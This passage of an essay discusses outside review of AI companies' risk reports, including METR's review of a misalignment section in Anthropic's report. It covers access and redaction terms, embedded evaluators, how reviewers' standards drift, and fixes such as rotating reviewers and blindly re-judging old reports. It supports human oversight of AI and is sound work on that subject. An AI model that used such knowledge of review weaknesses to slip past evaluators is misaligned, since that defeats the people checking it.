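The terms of access have also changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's researchers saw far more internal data for the reviews it published in November. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose that it had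 done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

Amodei wants to go further and have evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators should see problems that a written report would leave out, but they will also live through the same uneventful months as the staff and may come to share the staff's sense of what is normal.

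Even distant reviewers are prone to drift, because each time they judge a risk to be low and no disaster follows, they gain a little confidence in their standard, whether or not they have earned it. Suppose a company's officials and its outside reviewer have both drifted to a threshold of 1.5, so each would miss 31 percent of dangers. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same danger only about 10 percent of the time. If they rely on the same tests and the same disaster-free record, the figure could be close to 31 percent, in which case the second opinion would add very little.

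Replacing reviewers regularly would help, provided the new ones don't learn the standard from the old ones. Another safeguard is to judge old cases again. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American program that compares students' results over the years, scorers re-mark some answers from earlier years. If the new marks are systematically higher or lower, the scorers' standard has moved. Reviewers of AI risk reports could likewise re-judge old reports with the names and verdicts removed. They would have to use the threat model of the time, because a reviewer who has since learned that a capability is less dangerous than people feared would have good reason to reach a different verdict.
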